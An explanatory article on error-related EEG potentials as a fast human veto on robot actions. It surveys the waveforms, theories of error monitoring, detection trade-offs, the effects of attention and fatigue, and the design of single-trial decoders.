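# Error-related brain potentials as a fast human veto on machine actions

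## What are error-related potentials, and how could they act as a veto?

An error-related potential (ErrP) is a brief change in the brain's electrical activity after a person perceives an error. The error may be the person's own, another person's or a machine's. Electrodes on the scalp pick up the change within a few hundred milliseconds, and the person does not have to say or do anything to produce it. Since about 2000, engineers have tried to use it as a signal that stops or corrects a machine.

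DelPreto, Salazar-Gomez and colleagues, in *Plug-and-Play Supervisory Control Using Muscle and Brain Signals*, built such a system around a mock drilling job. A volunteer in an electrode cap sits behind a Baxter robot and looks at a dummy piece of aircraft fuselage with three drilling targets. A light shows for a tenth of a second which target is the right one. About 750 ms later the robot's arm starts towards one of the three, and in 30% of trials the software is set to send it to a wrong target. The volunteer only watches and judges. A computer examines the volunteer's brain activity in the first 800 ms after the arm lifts off the table and halts the arm if it finds an ErrP. The volunteer then picks the right target with small hand movements, which electrodes on the forearm detect, and the robot carries on.

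The cap records the electroencephalogram (EEG), the brain's electrical activity as it reaches the scalp. Each electrode measures some millionths of a volt, summed over very many nerve cells. Most of that voltage is unrelated to the robot and comes from other brain activity, blinks, tense muscles, and electrical interference in the room. *You Are Wrong!* (Ferrez and Millán, 2005) gives an idea of the proportions. Each volunteer's average error response fit on an axis reaching 4 microvolts either side of zero, but single responses from one of the same volunteers needed an axis reaching 20.

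Neuroscientists usually deal with this by averaging. They repeat the event many times, line up the recordings at the moment it happened, and take the mean. The response that the event evokes each time stays in the mean, while activity with no fixed relation to the event tends to cancel. If this background activity has a standard deviation of σ in one recording, its standard deviation in the mean of N independent recordings is σ/√N. For example, a 4-microvolt response is hard to see in one recording if the background has a standard deviation of 10 microvolts. Averaging a hundred recordings reduces that standard deviation to 1 microvolt, so the response is clearly visible.

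For a veto to work, the computer has to decide from a single stretch of noisy EEG whether the person noticed the robot's mistake. It can't wait for a hundred repetitions. Researchers call this single-trial detection, and it accounts for most of the technical difficulty of the subject. The waveforms described below are all averages, so a single response may not look much like them.

### The waveform

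The best-known error-related potential follows a person's own mistake. Falkenstein, Hohnsbein and colleagues (1991), in *Effects of crossmodal divided attention on late ERP components*, had people choose quickly between two responses to sights or sounds, and averaged the EEG separately for right and wrong choices. Experiments like this revealed a sharp negative peak after errors, the error-related negativity (ERN). It appears over the front and middle of the scalp about 50–100 ms after the wrong response, according to *Errare machinale est*, a review of the field by Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán (2014). A slower positive wave, the error positivity (Pe), follows further back on the head at roughly 200–500 ms, and researchers have linked it to awareness of the error.

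The ERN varies in size. Gehring, Goss and colleagues (1993), in *A Neural System for Error Detection and Compensation*, found that error-related activity was larger when people prioritized accuracy and smaller when they prioritized speed. Correct responses also produce a negative wave, though a smaller one. *Is there any electrophysiological evidence for subliminal error processing?* cites evidence that this wave reflects the same underlying brain activity as the ERN, whereas the Pe is absent after correct responses. A detector that relies on the early peak therefore has to distinguish a large wave from a small one, which is harder than detecting whether a wave is present.

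Sometimes people learn only afterwards that they chose badly, as in a gambling task where the result appears on a screen. The negative peak then follows this feedback rather than the choice. It is called the feedback-related negativity, and Chavarriaga and colleagues place it 200–300 ms after the feedback appears.

Watching someone else make an error has a similar effect. In 2004 a group in Nijmegen recorded 16 people first while they performed a joystick task and then while they watched an experimenter perform it. The negative peak came 80 ms after their own errors and 252 ms after the experimenter's. The onlooker's peak is later because an onlooker has to see the movement first, whereas people who move the wrong hand have information about that movement from the moment they begin it (the ERN starts at about the same time as the wrong response). A person supervising a machine is an onlooker,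 so a veto on a machine can't use the ERN's peak within 100 ms.

It was uncertain at first whether machine errors would produce a response at all. Schalk and colleagues (2000), in *EEG-based communication*, looked for one in people who were steering a cursor with their own brain rhythms. When the cursor ended on the wrong target, a positive potential appeared at the top of the head, peaking at about 180 ms, and the researchers suggested that a computer could use it to cancel the selection. It was not entirely clear whose error caused the response, because either the user or the decoder could have sent the cursor to the wrong target.

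Ferrez and Millán removed that doubt by showing that a machine's mistake alone can produce an error response. Three volunteers pressed a left or right key to move a simulated robot, and the interface moved it the wrong way in 20% of steps. An error response followed even though the volunteers had pressed the correct key. *Error-Related EEG Potentials Generated During Simulated Brain–Computer Interaction* (Ferrez and Millán, 2008) repeated the work with five people, a new display and 64 electrodes instead of 32. The average signal after wrong steps minus the average after correct ones had a positive peak about 200 ms after the wrong movement appeared, a negative peak at 250 ms, a larger positive peak at 320 ms and a broad negative peak at 450 ms. All four were strongest over the fronto-central scalp and looked much the same when the volunteers came back three months later.

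These times are only a guide. With the earlier display, the main negative peak came at 270 ms and the positive one between 350 and 450 ms. Chavarriaga and colleagues describe a comparison in which six people monitored a cursor, a simulated robot arm and a real one. The shape and height of the response stayed consistent across the three tasks, but its timing shifted, which makes detection harder for a computer trained to look for a peak at a particular moment.

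The response probably arises mainly in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. Ferrez and Millán estimated the sources of their four peaks and placed the first three in this region and the fourth in the neighbouring pre-supplementary motor area. Scalp recordings alone cannot confirm the location, because many different patterns of activity inside the head would produce the same voltages outside it, so any estimate relies on added assumptions. But brain imaging and recordings from electrodes inside the skull support the same location for errors that people make themselves. The evidence is weaker for responses to feedback, because some imaging studies found no extra cingulate activity when the feedback was negative.

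### Stopping, reversing and teaching

Most brain-computer interfaces require the user to produce a command, for instance by imagining a hand movement. ErrP systems are passive brain-computer interfaces, which read brain activity that the user does not deliberately produce as a command, so the user needs no training to produce it. Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy (2026) point out in *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* that the user still has an active role, and that how engaged the user is can affect whether an ErrP occurs. Someone who has stopped paying attention to the robot may produce little for the computer to detect.

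Once a computer has detected an ErrP, it can respond in several ways. The simplest is to stop the action, and this is the use properly called a veto. DelPreto and colleagues stop a robot arm that is already moving. Ferrez and Millán proposed intervening earlier, with an interface that displays the command it is about to send, waits for the user's reaction, and drops the command if an ErrP follows. The wrong action then never begins, but there is a short wait before every action, including the correct ones.

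A system can also reverse the action or replace it with another. Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues, in *Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals*, had Baxter choose between two objects, and an ErrP sent the arm to the other one. This works with two options, but with three, the ErrP shows only that the choice was wrong, not which choice would have been right, so the drilling system also needed hand gestures.

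The last use is teaching. The ErrP serves as a penalty in reinforcement learning, a method in which a program adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward and less punishment. The penalty makes the program less likely to repeat the action that provoked the ErrP, but it doesn't affect the action already under way. This use makes some sense because many algorithms learn from the difference between expected and actual outcomes, and Chavarriaga and colleagues report mounting evidence that the brain generates the ErrP in response to such a difference.

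### Delay and error rates

Whether an ErrP can serve as a veto depends on how long the system takes to act and how often it is wrong.

The delay begins when the machine's mistake becomes visible. The person's brain takes a few hundred milliseconds to respond, and the computer must record enough of that response to judge it. Ferrez and Millán used the EEG from 150 to 650 ms after the wrong movement. Salazar-Gomez and colleagues recorded for 800 ms, and the computer then needed only 10–30 ms to decide. The machine then has to stop, which takes longer for a heavy arm than for a cursor. Faster processors would barely help, because nearly all of the delay is spent waiting for the brain's response. A designer can shorten the recording, but a window that closes at 300 ms misses the two later peaks that Ferrez and Millán found at 320 and 450 ms, and deciding on less evidence tends to produce more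 errors.

The true positive rate (TPR), or sensitivity, is the share of the machine's errors that the detector catches. The true negative rate (TNR), or specificity, is the share of correct actions that it lets pass. A false stop is a halt when the machine has made no error. The base rate is the share of the machine's actions that are errors, which depends on the machine and its task, not on the detector.

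In their 2005 experiment, where 20% of the machine's steps were wrong, Ferrez and Millán recognised on average 79.9% of the wrong steps and 82.4% of the correct ones, each from a single trial. They calculated these figures from recordings afterwards. If a detector did equally well while the machine was running, a hundred actions would turn out roughly as follows.

| | Detector halts the machine | Detector lets it continue | Total |
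|---|---|---|---|
| Machine makes an error | 16 (caught errors) | 4 (missed errors) | 20 |
| Machine acts correctly | 14 (false stops) | 66 (correct actions passed) | 80 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The first row gives the TPR, 16 out of 20, and the second gives the TNR, 66 out of 80. The detector reduces the number of wrong actions that go through from 20 in a hundred to 4. But the machine now halts 30 times, and 14 of those halts interrupt correct actions. Nearly half of the halts are false even though both rates are around 80%, because correct actions outnumber errors four to one, so misclassifying a small share of them produces almost as many halts as the errors do.

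The same table shows why accuracy alone is not enough to judge a detector. This detector classifies 82 of the hundred actions correctly, but one that never halted anything would classify 80 correctly and be worthless as a veto. Achanccaray and colleagues reviewed 13 articles on ErrPs in human-robot collaboration, all of them laboratory work, and found average detection accuracies between 54% and 87.2%. Interpreting these accuracies requires the TPR, the TNR and the base rate of errors. In most of those experiments, the researchers had programmed the robot to err in 20–35% of trials, far more often than anyone would tolerate in a working machine.

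The detector typically computes a score for each stretch of EEG and halts the machine if the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more errors but causes more false stops. Salazar-Gomez and colleagues set their threshold with a formula that weighted sensitivity at 0.7 and specificity at 0.3, because a missed robot error could injure someone.

The harm from a false stop depends on what the system does next. Merely stopping loses or delays a correct action, while switching to the opposite action turns it into an error. If the detector in the table's example switched the machine's choice at each of its 30 halts, it would correct the 16 errors it caught but turn the 14 false stops into errors. The machine would end with 82 correct actions out of 100, against 80 with no detector. Ferrez and Millán compared stopping and switching by how much information a user could convey per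 command through a two-choice interface that was right 80% of the time. Stopping increased this by 72% on average, and switching by only 14%. For the volunteer whose ErrPs were hardest to detect, with both rates near 75%, switching made the interface worse than having no detector, while stopping still improved it by 42%.

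## Which machine mistakes make a watching person's brain respond?

A detector can find an ErrP only if the machine's mistake produced one, and some mistakes do not. Neuroscientists disagree about what triggers the response. The two main theories began as explanations of people's own errors, and they differ on whether only watching a mistake should trigger it.

### Two theories of the response

Holroyd and Coles (2002), in *The Neural Basis of Human Error Processing*, built their theory on recordings from dopamine cells in the midbrains of monkeys. A monkey learns to press a lever when a light comes on, and gets a reward for it. At first the cells fire in a burst when the reward arrives. Once the monkey has learned the task, the burst comes when the light appears, and the reward itself produces none. If the experimenter then withholds the reward, the cells fire less than usual at the moment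 it was due. The cells seem to signal how much better or worse things have turned out than the animal expected. Learning theorists call this quantity a reward prediction error. In a simple form it is

δ = r + V(after) − V(before)

where r is the reward that arrives at that moment, and V is the reward that the animal still expects, just before and just after the event.

Holroyd and Coles proposed that when δ is negative, the dip in dopamine releases cells in the anterior cingulate cortex from inhibition and so produces the ERN. The ERN comes when the brain first has evidence that the outcome will be worse than expected. This happens when someone presses the wrong key, when a gambler sees a losing result, or when a person watching a robot sees its arm head for the wrong target. The theory therefore predicts a response in the onlooker, and a larger one if the onlooker had expected the machine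 to get it right.

Yeung, Botvinick and Cohen (2004), in *The Neural Basis of Error Detection*, explain the ERN without reference to reward. They modelled a task in which people see a row of letters such as SSHSS and press a left-hand key if the middle letter is H or a right-hand key if it is S. With SSHSS, the outer letters sometimes provoke a hasty right-hand press. The brain keeps analysing the display after the press and soon activates the left-hand response too. Both responses are then briefly active, and on this theory the ERN reflects the conflict between them. A computer simulation reproduced the ERN's timing and several of its other known properties, including its larger size when people put accuracy before speed.

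This theory fits onlookers badly because someone who has pressed nothing has no wrong response in progress to conflict with the right one. Yeung and colleagues acknowledged that they could not yet explain the negative wave after feedback, which can occur even when the person has made no response. One possible explanation is that onlookers respond covertly, and the Nijmegen joystick experiment gives this some support. Van Schie, Mars and colleagues (2004) reported in *Modulation of activity in medial frontal and motor cortices during error observation* that the correctness of the experimenter's movement affected activity in the onlookers' motor cortex as well as in their medial frontal cortex. An onlooker's brain may therefore partly prepare a movement of its own. It is less clear that it would do so when watching a cursor or a drilling robot, neither of which moves like a hand.

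The reward theory also has some trouble explaining onlookers' responses. It treats the anterior cingulate cortex as a controller of the person's own movements, and *Slip or fallacy?*, a study of how pianists process wrong notes, treats the response to other people's errors as evidence against that. But the idea of a prediction error can hold without this anatomical claim, and it is the more useful of the two theories for designing a veto because it predicts when a watcher should respond and how strongly.

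### Error or surprise?

It's also possible that the response follows any event the person did not expect, whether or not it is an error. Somon, Campagne and colleagues (2022), in *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision*, favour a theory of this kind, in which the medial frontal cortex responds most when an expected outcome fails to occur. The response would then depend on the size of δ but not on its sign.

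In most experiments the machine rarely makes errors, so its errors are also surprising and both explanations fit. Raising the error rate makes it possible to distinguish between them. Suppose a watcher values a correct action at 1 and an error at 0, and bases expectations only on how often each has occurred. The prediction error then depends on the error rate as follows.

| Share of actions that are errors | δ after an error | δ after a correct action |
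|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.8 | +0.2 |
| 50% | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 70% | −0.3 | +0.7 |

If the brain response depends on negative values of δ, it should shrink as errors become common but still differ between errors and correct actions. If it depends only on the size of δ, errors and correct actions should produce similar responses when 50% of actions are errors, and correct actions should produce the larger response when 70% are errors.

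Chavarriaga and colleagues report two tests in which the machine made frequent errors, 50% of the time in one and 40% in the other. The errors still produced an ErrP of the usual form, but with a lower amplitude. In *Error, rather than its probability, elicits specific electrocortical signatures* (2018), 25 people in a virtual-reality room watched, from a first-person viewpoint, an avatar reaching for a glass. The avatar failed more often than it succeeded (Somon and colleagues give the share of errors as 70%), and the failures still produced the typical electrical signs of error monitoring. The rare successes instead produced a stronger drop in the alpha rhythm, at around 10 cycles per second, which the researchers connect with attention to novel events. In a behavioural study, *Disentangling the impacts of outcome valence and outcome frequency*, volunteers took turns at a letter task with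 a supposed partner. They were slower on their own turn after seeing the partner make an error, even when the partner was wrong 80% of the time.

So rarity alone doesn't explain the response. But people don't base their expectations only on frequency. If a light has just marked the left-hand target, a volunteer somewhat expects the robot to go left, however often it has gone wrong before. *Sharing errors with human and non-human agents*, a brain-imaging study, found that errors activated the usual monitoring regions even at an error rate of 50%. It attributes this to a cue at the start of each trial, which set up an expectation that the high error rate did not override. The high-error experiments therefore don't rule out a broader version of the surprise theory, in which the brain responds when an action doesn't match what the person thought would happen next.

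Two experiments with a shell game tested that version. Observers watched a player follow a ball under one of two moving shells and then point to a shell. The observers could see the ball throughout. In some trials the ball changed shells without the player knowing, so the observers expected a wrong choice. In these trials, Kobza and Bellebaum found a larger negative wave over the front and middle of the scalp after unexpected correct choices than after expected wrong ones.

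Albrecht and Bellebaum (2020), in *Effects of trait empathy and expectation on the processing of observed actions*, repeated the game with 33 observers and a fictitious player who was right exactly half the time. In some trials they stopped the game and asked observers which shell the player would pick, to measure expectation. A negative wave about 160 ms after the choice was larger the less observers had expected that choice. The effect was small and came earlier than the one in the first experiment. *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision*, a review, places the wave after observed errors at 230–250 ms in most tasks and at 135–150 ms in a few, so it is unclear whether the 160 ms wave is the same response. A later wave, at about 335 ms, did not vary with expectation. It was larger after errors than after correct choices, but only when the shells moved so fast that observers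 could not predict the player well.

Observers of the shell game may have been reacting to the player's slip rather than to their own surprise. The player wants to find the ball but has been misled about where it is, so a correct choice after a secret swap is a slip from the player's point of view. Albrecht and Bellebaum introduced the fast shells to distinguish between these explanations, since speed changes what the observer expects but not what counts as a slip. The early wave supported the surprise explanation, but I think the later wave makes the result mixed.

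The later positive waves depend more clearly on expectation. One of them, the P300, appears roughly 300 ms or more after a rare or important event. Hajcak, Holroyd and colleagues varied the probability of negative feedback between 25% and 75%, and the P300 was larger after unexpected feedback, whether positive or negative. *Learning From the Slips of Others* found a related effect in people watching automated agents. The positive wave after an error was larger when the algorithm seldom erred than when it erred often, while the earlier negative wave did not differ reliably. The largest positive peak of the ErrP, at about 320 ms, falls in the same period as the P300, so a detector that uses this peak is likely to pick up surprise as well as error.

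This matters for a veto because a machine can be right in a way its supervisor did not expect. A robot arm may swing wide to avoid a cable the person has not noticed. If the swing surprises the person, the EEG may resemble an ErrP closely enough to halt the arm. Laboratory measurements of false stops mostly leave this case out, because the correct actions in those experiments are the ones the volunteers expected. A detector could halt only 10% of expected correct actions but a much larger share of surprising correct ones.

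### The watcher has to know what was right

An ErrP reflects the watcher's judgement of an action, which may be mistaken. A person can recognise an error only by comparing the action with some idea of the right one, which experimenters usually supply. In the drilling task of DelPreto and colleagues, it came from the brief flash of light. A volunteer who missed the flash would have had no basis for objecting to the robot's choice, and one who misread it would have objected to a correct choice.

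Somon and colleagues used a task in which the watcher has to work out whether the machine's choice is correct. An aircraft symbol flies up a radar screen towards an obstacle, and the simulator announces that it will turn left or right. Five more obstacles make one of the turns unsafe. The display freezes, and a second later the volunteer reports whether the announced turn is correct. The 18 volunteers judged 97.6% of the turns correctly. The researchers left the misjudged turns out of their EEG analysis, so their averages include only the errors that volunteers had recognised.

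Even so, the response differed from the textbook one. The clearest difference between errors and correct turns came at 530–610 ms, when the voltage was lower after errors. The expected negative peak at 200–300 ms did not show up in the main statistical test, although a further test found it slightly deeper after errors (−3.2 microvolts against −2.5). The late difference was reliable only for easy layouts, where the extra obstacles were in a line, and not for difficult ones, where they were scattered. This is weak evidence that harder judgements blur the signal, because a direct comparison of the two layouts found no difference. But it suggests that a detector trained on a simple cursor task might do poorly with a supervisor who has to read a complicated display.

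People can also judge a machine's action against their own intention. Kim and Kirchner (2023), in *Detection of tactile-based error-related potentials (ErrPs) in human-robot interaction*, had eight people bend and straighten an arm inside a powered brace. In about a fifth of the movements, the brace pushed the wrong way for a quarter of a second. The volunteers felt the error instead of seeing it, and a computer could still detect the brain response well. They knew which way they meant to move, so they did not have to work out what the brace should have done.

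An experiment described by Yeung and colleagues is an apparent exception to the need for recognition. People had to look away from a flash but often glanced towards it first. They corrected many of these glances without noticing them, and the ERN was as large as after the glances they did notice. But their brains already had the instruction and could compare the movement with it. A supervisor who does not know which target is right has no such instruction to compare against, so an ERN that occurs without awareness does not help with errors that are beyond the supervisor's knowledge.

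### Large, small and gradual errors

Errors also differ in how easy they are to see. Iwane, Sobolewski and colleagues (2023), in *EEG error-related potentials encode magnitude of errors and individual perceptual thresholds*, asked 16 people to steer a cursor to a target with a joystick. In 30% of trials, the computer rotated the cursor's direction partway through. The rotation was 20°, 40° or 60° in the first two sessions, and larger rotations produced larger and earlier peaks in the error-related potential.

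The researchers trained a detector for each person on the first session and tested it on the second, about six weeks later. They tried time-locked detection, in which the computer is given the time the rotation began, and asynchronous detection, in which it scans the EEG continuously. The table gives the share of trials that the detector classified as containing an ErrP.

| Rotation | Time-locked detection | Asynchronous detection |
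|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 5% |
| 20° | 62% | 35% |
| 40° | 88% | 60% |
| 60° | 94% | 72% |

A single TPR for a detector can be misleading. The same detector caught nearly all of the 60° errors but missed more than a third of the 20° ones, so its overall TPR depends on which errors the experimenter included.

In the third session, the rotations ran from 3° to 60° in steps of 3°, and after each trial the volunteers said whether they had noticed one. On average, they began to answer "maybe" at about 8° and "yes" at about 12°. The time-locked detector reported an ErrP in 90% of the trials answered "yes", 22% of those answered "maybe" and 7% of those answered "no". People who noticed smaller rotations also tended to produce detectable ErrPs at smaller rotations (rank correlation 0.60), though with 16 people the strength of that relation is uncertain.

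The detector's output rose with the size of the rotation up to about 30° and then levelled off. This may explain why an earlier experiment found no difference in the ErrP between rotations of 45° and 180°, since both are above 30°. The same pattern appeared in a control experiment, both when volunteers steered and when they watched a playback, so it seems to apply to onlookers.

Error size here means how far the cursor visibly strayed, which may not match the harm an error would do. A drill that is two millimetres off may ruin a part or injure someone, yet look almost right from where the supervisor sits. These results suggest that the supervisor's brain would respond to such an error late and weakly, or not at all.

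Slow errors raise a similar difficulty. A cursor that has travelled a distance d at an angle θ from its proper course is d × sin θ away from that course. After 10 centimetres, a 60° rotation has put the cursor 8.7 centimetres off course, and a 10° rotation only 1.7. The small rotation starts just as abruptly, but the visible error grows about a fifth as fast. An error with no abrupt start, such as a vehicle drifting out of its lane, should be harder still to detect, because people will recognize it at a different moment each time. Even if each response has a normal peak, the peaks don't line up, so the average comes out flat. A detector that examines a fixed stretch of EEG may miss the responses for the same reason. There is little evidence on gradual errors. Iwane and colleagues point out that most earlier experiments on continuous movement used abrupt stops, errors that always came at the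 same moment, or a device that failed to reach its target.

### Attention, workload and boredom

Even an error that a person can see and recognise may produce a weak response if the person is not much involved. Chavarriaga and colleagues note that ErrPs tend to be smaller when people monitor a device than when they control it. Their illustration compares averages from two separate experiments, with four and six people, so some of the difference may come from the people or the set-up. Other results are consistent with this. In *Beyond passive observation*, people watched a virtual hand move its fingers under the control of a brain-computer interface. The early waves were more negative after wrong movements, but the difference was not statistically significant. Somon and colleagues cite their earlier finding that the P300 was smaller when a system made the error than when a person did. They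 suggest that people supervise automation less actively because they trust it.

A supervisor with other work has less attention for the machine. Achanccaray and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by John and colleagues in which volunteers played a game by moving the end of a robot arm while doing mental arithmetic of varying difficulty. The arm stopped unexpectedly in 33% of trials. The ErrP after these stops was smaller when the arithmetic was hard, which the researchers took as a sign that the volunteers were less aware of the error. The volunteers had their hands on the robot and could feel it stop, so workload might have a larger effect on a supervisor who only watches. An unexpected stop is also both a surprise and an error, and the experiment cannot show whether the workload weakened the response to the surprise or to the error.

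The same review covers an experiment on boredom by Fuji and Natsume, also from 2024. Volunteers explored a large virtual maze with a robot. At each junction the robot asked them which way to go, but in 30% of trials it then took a different direction. In the second half of the task, some volunteers became bored and their ErrPs shrank. Boredom may not be the only cause, because by then the volunteers had also seen many wrong turns, and a robot ignoring advice is less surprising when it happens often.

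In a longer study by Somon and colleagues, each volunteer supervised the aircraft simulator for about 75 minutes on each of two days. Each day, 40% of the simulator's 150 avoidance manoeuvres were wrong. Between the start and end of a session, average boredom rose from 4.1 to 6.3 on a 0-to-10 scale and sleepiness from 3.7 to 6.0 on a 1-to-9 scale, but the volunteers' judgements stayed just as accurate.

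In the EEG, the averaged potentials did not change detectably over the session, but theta activity did. Theta, a rhythm of 4–8 cycles per second that usually increases after errors, was stronger after errors than after correct turns at the beginning of the session. By the end it had weakened after errors, and the difference was no longer reliable. A detector that relied on theta might therefore lose sensitivity during a session, while one that relied on the averaged waveform might not. The evidence that the averaged waveform stays stable is weak, because the comparison used only the first two and last two blocks of each session, which gave at most 40 errors per volunteer at each end. The researchers suggest that theta may have fallen because people saw so many errors that they got used to judging them and needed less effort.

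Staying attentive is harder for working supervisors than it was for Somon's volunteers, who had to give a verdict on every manoeuvre before the frozen simulation would continue. Someone who watches a reliable machine may have nothing to report for hours, and Somon and colleagues cite evidence that people's minds begin to wander more after 20 minutes of supervising an automated system. Reliability could also help, since a rare error is more surprising and should produce a larger response in a person who is still watching. The experiments on workload, boredom and long supervision cannot show which effect is stronger, because their machines went wrong in 30–40% of trials.

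## How does a computer recognise the signal in a single moment of EEG?

When a watcher's brain responds to a machine's mistake, the computer has to find that response in one noisy recording. Engineers treat this as a classification problem. They collect recordings from moments when they know whether the machine erred, and a program finds which numerical differences in the recordings distinguish errors from correct actions. The result is a decoder, a fixed calculation that scores each new stretch of EEG.

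The main obstacle is a shortage of examples. One second of EEG from 48 electrodes contains thousands of numbers, but a volunteer can sit through only a few hundred trials. When there are far more numbers than trials, a program can nearly always find an accidental pattern that separates the examples perfectly but fails on new recordings. Most steps in a decoder therefore reduce the EEG to fewer, more informative numbers, called features.

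### A time-locked decoder

In 2017, Salazar-Gomez and colleagues built a decoder for Baxter's choice between two objects. The decoder is time-locked, so it needs an exact record of when the arm began to move. To get one, they fixed a switch to the underside of the arm. The table holds the switch down while the arm rests, and the switch releases the instant the arm lifts. The switch connects directly to the EEG equipment because a signal sent through the robot's software would give a less precise time.

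For 800 ms from that instant, the computer samples the EEG at 48 electrodes 256 times a second, which gives nearly 10,000 numbers. A filter then removes fluctuations slower than 1 cycle per second (Hz) or faster than 80 Hz. Next, the computer subtracts the average of all 48 electrodes from each one to remove noise that they share. Finally, it keeps only the data from nine electrodes near the top of the head, about 1,800 numbers, because the error response is strong there and blinks and muscle activity are weaker.

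The computer compares these with two templates: the average of the training trials in which the robot chose wrongly, and the average of those in which it chose correctly. For each of the nine electrodes, it calculates how closely the new recording follows each template (their correlation) and subtracts the correlation with the correct-choice template from the correlation with the error template. This gives nine features. A positive value means the recording looks more like an error.

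Another 190 features capture how the electrodes relate to each other. First, an algorithm called xDAWN looks for weighted sums of the electrodes in which the evoked response stands out most from the background. Five such sums for each template give ten filtered traces, which the computer places alongside the nine traces from the new trial. It then calculates the covariance of every pair, a measure of how far two traces rise and fall together. The covariance between an electrode and a template trace is large when the new recording has the template's shape at the right time. The covariance between two electrodes describes how the activity spreads over the scalp. Nineteen traces give 19 × 20 / 2 = 190 distinct values, counting each trace's covariance with itself. Tables of covariances obey constraints that ordinary lists of numbers do not, so straight-line distances between them can be misleading.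 A final step, called tangent-space projection, therefore converts each table into a list that simple linear methods can handle.

The score is a weighted sum of all 199 features. The training program chooses the weights by elastic-net regression, which penalises large weights. Without a penalty, 199 weights could fit the 50 training trials perfectly by chance.

The program then needs a threshold for the score. It tries different values on the training data and picks the one with the lowest cost, where

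cost = √[0.7 × (1 − TPR)² + 0.3 × (1 − TNR)²]

A perfect decoder would have a cost of 0. Suppose one threshold catches 80% of errors and passes 60% of correct actions, while a stricter one catches 60% and passes 80%. Their costs are 0.28 and 0.35, so the program picks the looser threshold, which misses fewer errors but causes more false stops. The formula leaves out the base rate of errors, so the program would choose the same threshold for a robot that errs in a third of its actions as for one that errs once in a thousand.

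The decoder began to control the robot after each volunteer had completed only one nine-minute block of 50 trials, and the researchers retrained the decoder after each later block. The robot chose wrongly about 30% of the time, so the first version of the decoder was trained on about 15 examples of errors.

### An asynchronous decoder

A switch suits a robot that makes one choice at a time. A robot that moves continuously can go wrong at any point, so a decoder must classify the EEG constantly, as *Asynchronous detection of error potentials* points out. Lopes-Dias, Sburlea and Müller-Putz (2019) did this in real time in *Online asynchronous decoding of error-related potentials during the continuous control of a robot*. Fifteen people steered a robot arm towards a target by moving their right hand on a table. In 30% of trials, the arm stopped following the hand partway and rose 5 cm. If the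 computer detected an ErrP, the arm came down and the volunteer regained control.

Calibration took 240 trials. The researchers took the EEG from each error trial between 300 and 750 ms after the arm began to rise. With 61 electrodes sampled 500 times a second, this 450 ms window contains about 13,700 voltages. Correct trials had no such event to align with, so the researchers used a window starting 1.3 seconds into the movement, when an error could have occurred.

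Many of these voltages are nearly redundant, because neighbouring electrodes and successive moments give similar values. Principal component analysis replaces them with weighted sums, ordered by how much each varies from trial to trial. Keeping enough sums to account for 99% of the variation left about 140 features per person. The method does not use information about which trials were errors, so discarding the last 1% could in principle remove a small but useful difference between error and correct trials.

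The classifier itself is a linear discriminant analysis, which gives each feature a weight according to

w = Σ⁻¹(μ(error) − μ(correct))

Here μ is the list of average feature values in each group, and Σ is the table of covariances between features. A feature gets a large weight if its average differs a lot between errors and correct actions compared with its usual variation. With 240 trials and 140 features, the estimate of Σ is poor, so some combinations of features will look less variable than they are and get too much weight. Shrinkage corrects for this by replacing Σ with (1 − λ)Σ + λνI, where ν is the average variance, I is a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and λ lies between 0 and 1. The larger λ is, the more the calculation treats all features as equally variable and unrelated.

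While the robot is running, the computer applies this classifier to the latest 450 ms of EEG, moves the window on by 18 ms and repeats. The classifier gives each window a probability of containing an ErrP. The computer reports an ErrP only if the probability exceeds the threshold in two consecutive windows.

Frequent checks make asynchronous detection hard. A correct trial lasted about two seconds, long enough for nearly 90 windows. If each window had a 1% chance of a false detection, independently of the others, almost 60% of correct trials would contain at least one. Requiring two detections in a row would reduce that share to below 1% under the same assumption. The real gain is smaller because consecutive windows share 432 of their 450 ms and so tend to be wrong together.

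A designer can also raise the threshold, but the detector will then miss more errors. Training uses only windows aligned with the response, whereas a sliding window sometimes contains only part of it. These difficulties help explain why Iwane and colleagues' detector missed more cursor errors when it had to scan continuously.

Lopes-Dias and colleagues set a separate threshold for each person, trying 41 values and choosing the one with the highest TPR × TNR after some smoothing. This product weights misses and false alarms equally. A correct trial counted as a true negative only if it contained no detection, so the TNR covers about two seconds of monitoring. The same threshold would produce far more false alarms over an hour.

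Scanning continuously doesn't make the decision much faster. The window that matches the training data ends 750 ms after the error, and the second detection adds 18 ms, so both decoders need about 0.8 seconds.

### Filters and the missing future

The two decoders also use different kinds of filter, and the difference affects how far anyone can trust results calculated after an experiment. The simplest smoothing filter is a moving average. Suppose a computer replaces each voltage by the mean of itself and its two neighbours:

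y(t) = [x(t − 1) + x(t) + x(t + 1)] / 3

A peak in the original stays in the same place, but the calculation at time t needs the voltage at t + 1, which does not exist yet. A live system can average only the present value and the two before it:

y(t) = [x(t − 2) + x(t − 1) + x(t)] / 3

This version is causal, meaning that it uses only the past and present. It also shifts the peak one step later.

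The filters in EEG decoders are more elaborate, but they involve the same choice. A zero-phase filter typically runs over the recording forwards and then backwards, so the delays cancel and the peaks stay in place. The backward run starts from the end of the recording, so it can't begin until the recording is finished.

Lopes-Dias and colleagues used a causal filter that keeps only 1–10 Hz, which noticeably changes the waveform. The average error response had a very small negative peak at 246 ms, a large positive peak at 354 ms and a broad negative peak at 568 ms. According to the researchers, the filter alone moved the negative peak usually seen at about 200 ms to after the positive one. A decoder trained on the usual waveform from zero-phase data would therefore be matched to the wrong pattern in a live recording.

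Salazar-Gomez and colleagues could use a zero-phase filter live because they applied it to the finished 800 ms recording, so the calculation used no later data. But filters distort the signal near the ends of a recording, and 800 ms is shorter than one cycle of the slowest wave this filter is meant to keep.

When researchers filter a whole session after recording it and then cut it into trials, the last values in each trial depend partly on EEG recorded after the trial's window closed. An analysis that seems to need only 600 ms of EEG may therefore have used more, which can make the decoder look faster or more accurate than it would be live. The size of the effect depends on the filter and the window, so readers can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

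### Calibration and reuse

A decoder needs examples from a machine that makes errors. A supervisor would have to watch the machine go wrong dozens of times before the veto worked, possibly on more than one day, since EEG varies between sessions. If the machine rarely fails, someone would have to stage the errors. Experimenters have tried using fewer errors. In *Towards unlocking motor control in spinal cord injured*, the calibration data for each person included 22 error trials. The researchers chose each person's time window from that person's average response. On average, the window began 450 ms after the error and lasted 385 ms.

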